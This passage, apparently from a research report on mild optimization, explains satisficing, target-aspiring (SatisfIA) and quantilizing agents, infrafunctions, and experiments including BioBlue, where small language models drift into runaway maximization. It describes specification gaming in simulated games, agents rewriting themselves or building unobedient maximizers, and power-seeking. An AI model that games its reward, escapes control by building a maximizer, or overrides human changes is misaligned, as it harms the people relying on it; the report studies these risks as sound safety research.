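3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average equal the current target.
4. After acting, it finds where the chosen action's target was between the lowest and highest totals for that action. It takes the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals for the new state as its next target.

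One of the project's examples is a household robot that aims for an average of 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking therefore yields 3 to 6 apples on average, and taking the bus yields 2 to 4. The robot could meet its target by walking to the market and buying one pack with a probability of five sixths, and otherwise staying at home.

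The robot could also take the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It buys one pack with probability ¾ and two packs otherwise. The average for the whole trip is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target is achievable, the algorithm guarantees that the expected total will equal the target exactly. The proof works backward from the last step, showing that neither the random choice nor the new target changes the expected total.

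The guarantee would also hold for an agent that tossed a weighted coin at the start and then maximized or minimized throughout. An AI asked to restore the preindustrial climate could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm is designed to avoid this through its choice of actions. But if an action can't achieve the current target, the algorithm gives it an extreme target, and the agent then maximizes or minimizes for the rest of the task. Using more moderate limits than the lowest and highest possible totals would reduce this danger.

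Updating the target solves Sally's problem. With a top prize of 12 paperclips, the show is worth between 8.5 and 10, and a target of 9.25 is halfway. If she wins the toss, her new target is halfway between 9 and 12, so she refuses the 9 paperclips half the time. Her expected total is (8 + 10.5)/2 = 9.25, and she doesn't need to rewrite herself.

### Several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities, which the agent never combines into one score. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The target is a region in a space with one dimension for apples, one for oranges and one for money. The region must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

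The set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm approximates it with a simplex, which is a triangle for two quantities. For d quantities, it finds d + 1 reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of the simplex. At each step, the agent freely picks one candidate action and adds up to d + 1 others that pull the average back toward the target. It gives the free choice as much probability as the target allows. In each new state, it shifts the target region to fit what is achievable there and shrinks it if necessary. The expected totals always end up in the original region, provided the region overlaps the first simplex and the model of the world is correct.

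An agent of this kind can drift away from maximizing. Suppose Sally starts as an ordinary satisficer with a threshold of 9. The show can be worth at most 10, so her range is 9 to 10, and its middle is two thirds of the way from 8.5 to 10. If she wins the toss, the middle of her new range is two thirds of the way from 9 to 12, and the range runs from 10.5 to 11.5. Refusing with certainty would be worth 12, which is above this range, so she is no longer allowed to refuse every time. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that begins as a satisficer can avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

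To test the algorithm's speed, Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in random environments with ten time steps and two actions per state. For d quantities, the algorithm needed on average fewer than 2d + 1 attempts to find suitable reference policies, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities. They could not prove a general bound. The result suggests that the method is practical for many targets at once, but the simulated agents could not change their own decision rule or build another agent.

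### Choosing among plans that meet the target

Many plans usually meet the target, and this freedom leaves room for safety criteria. Dima and colleagues give each action a loss g for each criterion and choose actions with probability proportional to

exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a)),

where the weights αⱼ say how much each criterion matters and β how strongly the agent favors low losses. They advise against simply taking the action with the lowest loss, since that would bring optimization back. If two actions have weighted losses of 1 and 3 and β is 1, the agent takes the safer one about 88 percent of the time.

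One criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to. In a world without chance, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, so eight possible futures score about 2.1 and 8,000 score about 9. The criterion discourages the agent from gathering broad powers, but it may favor building a maximizer that does not obey the agent, because such a maximizer could make the future very predictable and leave the agent little power to change it. Some impact measures have a similar weakness when the agent can build helpers.

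Another criterion compares the agent with a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar tasks. Suppose this policy would build a maximizer one time in a million and take a certain ordinary action a quarter of the time. If β and the criterion's weight are both 1, and we ignore later steps, the agent is 250,000 times less likely to build the maximizer than to take the ordinary action. This protection comes from the link to ordinary behavior, on which quantilizers base their choices.

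These criteria only affect which actions the agent considers, and the target takes priority over them. If the target is 10, but ordinary actions achieve at most 9 and a maximizer achieves 1,000, then the agent must build the maximizer with at least about 0.1 percent probability to reach the target. *Mild optimization* recommends giving a mild optimizer a small, clearly achievable goal and a penalty on impact. An easily achievable target matters here for the same reason.

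### Does the algorithm govern self-modification?

SatisfIA assumes that designers hard-code the decision algorithm, so learning cannot change it, and that the agent is entirely separate from its environment. Under these assumptions, the agent cannot rewrite itself. According to a note to the project's introduction, the agent might still cause others to maximize, an issue the note connects with reflective stability. The note suggests that a further rule against this would be needed, but treats it as beyond the project's scope.

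The algorithm therefore treats building a maximizer like any other action. If the maximizer would produce far more than the target, the algorithm can still assign a small probability to building it and balance that with an action that produces less. If the maximizer pursues some other goal and happens to produce the right amount, the target gives the algorithm no reason to avoid building it.

Even if a designer dropped the separation and let the agent edit its own program, updating the target would remove one reason for the agent to change its algorithm, because the existing algorithm can reach any achievable target exactly. The algorithm is therefore reflectively consistent, but it is not reflectively stable, because the agent would also accept any other successor with the right expected total.

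### Training agents to hit a target

The SatisfIA algorithm needs a good model of the world. In 2023, before the project adopted this approach, two of its members tried to train agents by trial and error to reach a target. They adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the future reward from each action.

The simplest version aimed, at every step, for a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst action to the best. In a repeated choice among slot machines, the average reward rose linearly with λ. But in a small simulated boat race the relation appeared to be quadratic, and in one simple constructed problem the expected reward was 20λ², so aiming halfway yielded 5 out of a possible 20. Setting λ below 1 guarantees that the agent doesn't maximize, but not that it stays far from maximizing.

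They then tried updating the target during the task. Subtracting each reward from the remaining target is easy, but it can leave a target that the agent can't reach. If the target is 10 and the agent unexpectedly receives 15, it would need a further −5. If this happens half the time and the agent gets exactly 10 otherwise, it averages 12.5 instead of 10.

Rescaling the target, as the later planning algorithm does, avoids this if the agent's estimates are accurate, but in training they often weren't. After 100,000 training steps on the boat race and the slot machines, the agents had settled on their behavior but still underestimated future rewards. After a million steps, rescaling did about as well as simple subtraction, though it still did poorly when the agent had to cross an empty grid. An agent that aims for a level needs accurate estimates, while an ordinary maximizer only needs to rank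 the best action first.

One result on the slot machines resembles the failure that Armstrong conceded. The agents underestimated later rewards, so they began each episode by choosing as a maximizer would and overshot the target. With more training, they learned to avoid rewards near the end of the episode, which brought the average back to the target. Nobody had intended this combination of maximizing and deliberate inefficiency.

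### Do language models hold a target?

Homeostasis is how living things keep quantities such as body temperature near a target, where too much is as harmful as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do something similar. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that newer models have long since surpassed. Each model played several simple text games ten times each, for 100 turns per game. On every turn, the model saw the full history and answered with one or two whole numbers.

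In the homeostasis games, the model decides how much to consume while random changes push a level up or down. It earns one point for each unit consumed, but loses 10 points for every unit of distance from the target if that distance is more than 10 units. Both models mostly succeeded with one level to control. With two independent levels, they repeatedly let one rise far above its target, often after many turns of sensible play.

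In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about 10 units of their targets for much of the game. Around turn 42 it began to consume more and more for the second level, which ended 227 units above its target. In another trial, it raised its consumption by five on most later turns, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. The level ended almost 11,000 units above the target. By then the model was losing more than 100,000 points a turn to gain about 325.

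A different game has two totals that should grow together. The model can add up to 10 units per turn, each added unit earns less as its total grows, and imbalance is penalized. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku added all its units to the first total from turn 11 onward and finished with 1,076 units in the first and 154 in the second. On the last turn, its 10 units earned about 0.9 points, when they would have earned about 6.3 in the second total, and the imbalance penalty was 460 points.

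*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that the models usually did not recover once they had started to fail. Telling them that balance was beneficial helped considerably but did not prevent every failure. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini first divided its 10 units equally, then shifted one unit per turn, and by turn six was giving all 10 to one total.

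*BioBlue* presents selected trials instead of overall failure rates, so it is better evidence of how these models fail than of how often. Models showed other patterns in a game where they managed a renewable resource. GPT-4o mini harvested too little and repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much without exhausting the supply. Models can also fail at long tasks in ways unrelated to maximizing. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test by Backlund and Petersson in which models run a vending machine business. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered.

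The *BioBlue* trials do not test Armstrong's argument, which is about an agent deliberately choosing to modify itself. The models in the trials had no option to change their decision rule. They were also not told to satisfice, since the prompts asked them to "optimise for the best rewards", and they failed at maximizing too, because balanced behavior would have earned more. The trials do show that a model can understand a target, hold it for dozens of turns, and then lose it without anyone changing its program.

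Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its recent answers instead of following its instructions, which would fit the regular steps of five especially well. It may fall back on unlimited maximization when it is uncertain. Long repetition may also shift its internal state. Or its training may have added separate goals together, so that a large gain on one can make up for neglect of another. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. If copying is the main cause, the runaway numbers are weak evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

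The remedy proposed with the last explanation is to train models on utility functions that flatten out or turn downward when there is too much of something. This would remove the reward for excess and make balance the best strategy. But an agent that maximized the expected value of such a function would still be a maximizer, with the same reason to remove every risk as any other maximizer of a bounded utility function.

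## Random choice anchored to ordinary behavior

A target range limits how much an agent achieves, but the agent can still use extreme means to achieve it. The quantilizer design limits how far an agent's choices depart from ordinary ones. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's post *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

### How a quantilizer chooses

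A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution, P, which gives each action its probability in ordinary behavior. P(a) might be the probability that a person in the same position would take action a. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It works down from the top, keeping actions until their combined base probability reaches q.
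3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The fraction q is a share of probability, so a single very common action can make up all of it. With q = 1, the agent imitates ordinary behavior. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that ordinary behavior includes.

Suppose an agent has to obtain some paperclips. Ordinary people buy a box (worth 8) 60 percent of the time, bend wire by hand (worth 9) 32 percent of the time, and rent a machine (worth 12) nearly all the rest of the time. They build a maximizer (worth 1,000) one time in a million.

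| q | Buy a box | Bend wire | Rent a machine | Build a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 32% | About 8% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% | About 80% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Certain |

A satisficer with a threshold of 9 that chose at random, with equal odds, among its acceptable options would build the maximizer one time in three. The quantilizer's chance of building it depends only on q and the base probability, so it would be the same even if the maximizer were worth a trillion.

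### Two bounds

If the agent keeps an action whole, the action's new probability, Q(a), is P(a)/q. An action at the cut gets less than that, and an action below it gets nothing. Therefore, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Adding up the probabilities gives the same bound for any group of actions. The group could be every way of creating a maximizer, including ways nobody has thought of. This is an advantage over a list of banned acts, because the designer doesn't have to define "maximizer" or anticipate the nearest unblocked strategy, as long as ordinary behavior rarely includes anything in the group.

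The bound on cost follows directly. Let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the first bound by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (expected cost of ordinary behavior)/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary behavior, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. MIRI reports that Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm has higher expected utility. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as ordinary behavior does, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, the strategy breaks the limit. A strategy that respects the limit for every possible harm must therefore keep every action within that 1/q ratio, and the best it can do is give the top actions as much probability as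 the ratio allows.

The guarantee covers only hidden harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also considers hidden benefits. He splits an action's true value into the part the designer wrote down and the part left implicit. If the implicit part has a lower limit but no upper one, a quantilizer's guarantee is weaker than the best that imitation or maximizing can offer. If it has neither limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, while imitation still has one. Suppose half of ordinary actions have hidden benefits of 1,000 and the other half hidden harms of 1,000. Ordinary behavior breaks even on average, but if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the written goal, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half and loses 1,000 every time.

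Carey also tested the method in three simulated games in which the written goal differed from the real one. A maximizing agent rewarded for moving a car to the right parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Another, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping, and a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the real goal than the maximizers in all three games. However, only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory gave them a guarantee. These results are mildly encouraging for badly written goals, but they don't show whether a quantilizer would rewrite itself as a maximizer, because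 none of the agents could rewrite itself.

### Why a rewrite gets no free pass

*Mild optimization* presents the quantilizer as possible progress toward mildness that is reflectively stable. According to the entry, a quantilizer isn't as willing as a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer. MIRI argues that maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer has to produce a certain spread of actions, and handing every decision to a maximizer would replace that spread with a single choice.

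A quantilizer also avoids Sally's difficulty on the game show, because it has no threshold to miss. As a quantilizer, she would draw from the top fraction q of what contestants ordinarily do. If one contestant in 20 turns down the 9 paperclips to collect the 10, and q is 0.01, she turns down the 9 every time without changing her program.

This protection is only probabilistic, though. Creating a maximizer usually has very high expected utility, so it normally falls in the top q fraction of actions that the quantilizer samples from, which multiplies its probability by 1/q. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer is then a hundred times as likely to create a maximizer as the people it imitates.

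Repetition makes this worse. The following figures are this report's own illustration. Suppose ordinary behavior creates a maximizer with probability one in a million at each choice, and q is 0.01. The chance per choice is then at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent choices at that limit, the chance of creating at least one maximizer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over 10,000 choices, the cumulative chance of a permanent change is about 63 percent, and it keeps rising toward certainty because the chance per choice is fixed. A status-quo default that always gives the same answer would not accumulate risk this way, as long as the default remained good enough.

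### Single acts and whole policies

An agent could instead quantilize once, over complete policies for all 1,000 choices, but this barely changes the figure above. Ordinary behavior has about a 0.1 percent chance of creating a maximizer somewhere in 1,000 choices, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 10 percent.

Quantilizing over whole policies limits harm from a combination of acts much more tightly than quantilizing at each step. Suppose building a maximizer takes three steps, and ordinary people take each step 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, so they complete all three one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes over whole policies with q = 0.01 can make this at most 100 times as likely, or one in 10,000. An agent that quantilizes at each step can make every step up to 100 times as likely, so it may build the maximizer every time. Over n steps, quantilizing at each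 step can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to 1/qⁿ, compared with 1/q for whole policies.

In an extreme example, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and ordinary behavior is to do each half the time. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the file as a program after a million entries. The AI's trades could be the code for a dangerous AI even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as usual. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't normally produce that sequence, but limiting how much likelier each trade can become doesn't rule it out.

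Whole-policy quantilization protects better against such combinations, but it leaves the agent less room to improve. If a whole policy can become at most 100 times more likely than usual, and the agent spreads that increase evenly over 1,000 choices, each choice can become only about 0.5 percent more likely. The agent must also evaluate complete policies, which is impossible in most realistic settings without some shortcut.

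*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an efficient way to quantilize in Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step among a fixed set of states. It treats the unknown harm as an unknown penalty added to the reward. Under this assumption, there is a best policy that depends only on the agent's current state, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But because the method assumes that harm accumulates through separate penalties for individual states, it can't capture a sequence of trades that is harmful only as a whole, unless the state includes a record of the trades.

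### Choosing the base distribution

The usefulness of the bounds depends on P. If P gives conversion a probability of q or more, and conversion ranks highest, the quantilizer converts with certainty. This could easily happen if P were a distribution over simple computer programs instead of human actions. Many of the highest-scoring programs might score well by creating an optimizer, and such programs would then make up nearly all of the top fraction.

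Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking results cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which makes every option equally likely. In their Pac-Man example, with q = 0.5 and a uniform base, the agent is more likely to survive than die in four of the six ways of assigning utilities, and more likely to die in the other two. If the base were instead ordinary behavior that led to death half the time and to each fruit a quarter of the time, survival would be more likely in two cases, death in two, and the chances equal in two. The protection against power-seeking therefore comes from a base distribution in which seizing power is rare, not from the random draw itself.

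Human behavior is the natural anchor, but people can't rewrite themselves as maximizers, so their behavior provides no base rate for that act. They do build software and hire helpers. Suppose they build a maximizing helper 0.5 percent of the time and a quantilizing helper 0.5 percent of the time, and these acts rank first and second in value. With q = 0.01, the agent builds each half the time, but with q = 0.005, it always builds the maximizer.

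Checking that an act is as rare as one in a million is also hard. To be 95 percent confident from observation alone, a designer would need about three million independent choices in which the act never occurred. Carey had 3,835 recorded attempts for the hopping game, of which the top 1 percent is about 38. A very accurate model of one person has the opposite problem, because it may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving no alternatives to rank. On the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AIs also called training a quantilizer an open problem.

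A designer could also cut off the top of the ranking. In the paperclip example, discarding the best thousandth before drawing would remove the maximizer. Cutting off the top can be the best policy if the utility function becomes unreliable quickly enough as scores rise. But if the agent's conversion into a maximizer ranked slightly lower, perhaps because the rewrite uses up some paperclips, it would survive the cut.

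Even a good base distribution limits what the agent can do. *Mild optimization* points out that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would apparently aim to fall short of them. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well than to tasks that nobody has managed.

### When quantilizers shape their successors

A quantilizer that improves itself has to decide which behavior its successor will treat as ordinary. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a post by Abram Demski, examines a system that makes this decision repeatedly. People supply an initial base distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way of scoring them. In each later round, one system from the previous round supplies the scoring method, another supplies the base distribution, and the process quantilizes again. Each round is meant to produce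 systems that interpret human feedback better than those from the round before.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* warns that the bound on risk may weaken with each round until it disappears. If each round takes the previous round's behavior as its base, then with q = 0.01 the chance of catastrophe can rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, then to one in 100, and then to certainty. A random choice can also do lasting damage if it picks a poor scoring method, because that method selects poor systems, which then supply the next scoring method.

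Demski notes that if each round were much better than the last at detecting catastrophes, the added risk could shrink quickly enough to keep the total small. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and halved every round, the total would be about one in 5,000. But he doesn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough, and he suspects that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point for such a system. A fixed base distribution taken from human behavior avoids this buildup of risk, but it prevents the agent from learning a better distribution.

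### A reason to keep randomizing

Even with a good base distribution, the agent might remove its own random draw. Under an ordinary utility function, a random choice among options is worth the average of those options, so it can never beat the best one. An agent that judged its decision rule by U alone would therefore find the draw wasteful whenever the kept actions differed in value. *Mild optimization* suggests that a quantilizer has a reason to randomize because it maximizes expected utility against an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, within a limit.

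Infrafunctions make this reason precise. An infrafunction represents an agent's goal as a set of possible utility functions instead of one. Technically, the set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a function it must also contain every continuous function that is at least as high everywhere. The agent scores each mixture of options by its expected value under whichever function in the set is least favorable to that mixture:

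score(mixture) = the lowest E[V | mixture] for any V in the set.

Suppose the set has one function that values option A at 10 and B at 0, and another that reverses these values. Choosing either option for certain scores 0 in the worst case, because the function that values it at 0 may be the right one. A fair coin toss between them is worth 5 under either function, so the agent prefers the toss to both options. Adding averages of the two functions, or functions with higher values, doesn't change this result.

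A quantilizer corresponds to a particular set. The agent has a utility function U but suspects that it contains errors. It assumes only that the average size of the error, weighted by the base distribution P, is at most some number ε. The errors could therefore be enormous for actions that are rare in ordinary behavior. The least favorable function puts the whole error where the agent has increased an action's probability the most, so the score is

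E[U] − ε × (the largest increase factor).

A quantilizer's largest increase factor is 1/q, so its penalty is ε/q. The table applies this to the paperclip example for two values of ε.

| Choice | Score if ε = 0.1 | Score if ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior | 8.54 | 8.64 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 10.41 | 11.40 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.08 | 10.76 | 12.01 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 2.10 | 12.05 |
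| Build the maximizer for certain | −99,000 | 500 |

When ε is 0.1, the best policy is to quantilize at q = 0.08. The agent avoids the maximizer because U could overstate its value by up to 100,000. When ε is 0.0005, U can overstate it by at most 500, so the agent deliberately builds the maximizer.

Other ways of measuring the error lead to other kinds of random choice. If the agent squares the errors before averaging, it increases each action's probability in proportion to how far the action's utility exceeds a cutoff. If it limits the largest error instead of the average, it takes nearly the best action that ordinary behavior includes, so worst-case evaluation doesn't by itself make an agent mild.

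### What the stability claim assumes

The claim that such agents are reflectively stable rests on a theorem about how they should update. Suppose an agent plans with an infrafunction, observes some history, then updates the infrafunction in a specified way and follows the result. By the original infrafunction, its overall policy scores at least as high as if it had rewritten itself to pursue any other goal. The agent therefore never expects to gain by replacing its set of utility functions with a single one.

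The update requires the agent to consider what it would have done if events had gone differently. Because the agent evaluates the worst case, it directs effort toward the possible utility functions that are doing badly. If one of them would have done very well under other events, the agent can give it less attention under the actual ones. An agent that ignored those alternatives would update differently, and the theorem wouldn't cover it.

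The theorem's guarantee is "at least as high", so a different rule could tie. It also uses the original infrafunction as the standard of comparison. In the second column of the table, the agent follows its infrafunction perfectly and keeps it until building the maximizer. The theorem supports keeping the goal, but whether pursuing that goal involves creating a maximizer depends on ε and P.

For this reason, critics of the stability claim argue that the stability comes mostly from the assumed bound on error. If the bound is true, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses one policy at the start is already stable in the sense that matters, because it will rarely choose a policy that builds a disastrous optimizer. Any such policy must have a very low base probability, or the average error would exceed the bound. The hard part is finding a base distribution for which a tight bound is true, and the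 theorem doesn't help with that.

On this view, infrafunctions may still be useful for representing caution. A designer could draw simple boundaries around familiar situations and have the agent assume that things could go much worse outside them. An agent that applied the same caution to its helpers' acts as to its own could predict what a dangerous helper would do and reject it. But if the boundaries apply to the state of the world, the agent also has a reason to stop people from changing the world in unfamiliar ways.

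Another worry is that the base distribution might include self-modification. In the extreme case, ordinary behavior always begins with the agent rewriting itself to stop quantilizing. Every action it could draw would then be a rewrite, so it would convert at once for any q. The agent acts as though U is reliable on ordinary actions, but U may not be reliable when those actions include conversion.

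One answer is to take P from an agent already known to be safe, such as a person working through a limited interface. P would then exclude rewriting a quantilizer's program, though it might still include building a successor. But someone has to establish that the agent is safe, and testing it often enough to measure its rare behavior means letting it take its most dangerous actions. A narrower P limited to well-understood actions would be easier to check, but would leave the quantilizer little room for improvement.
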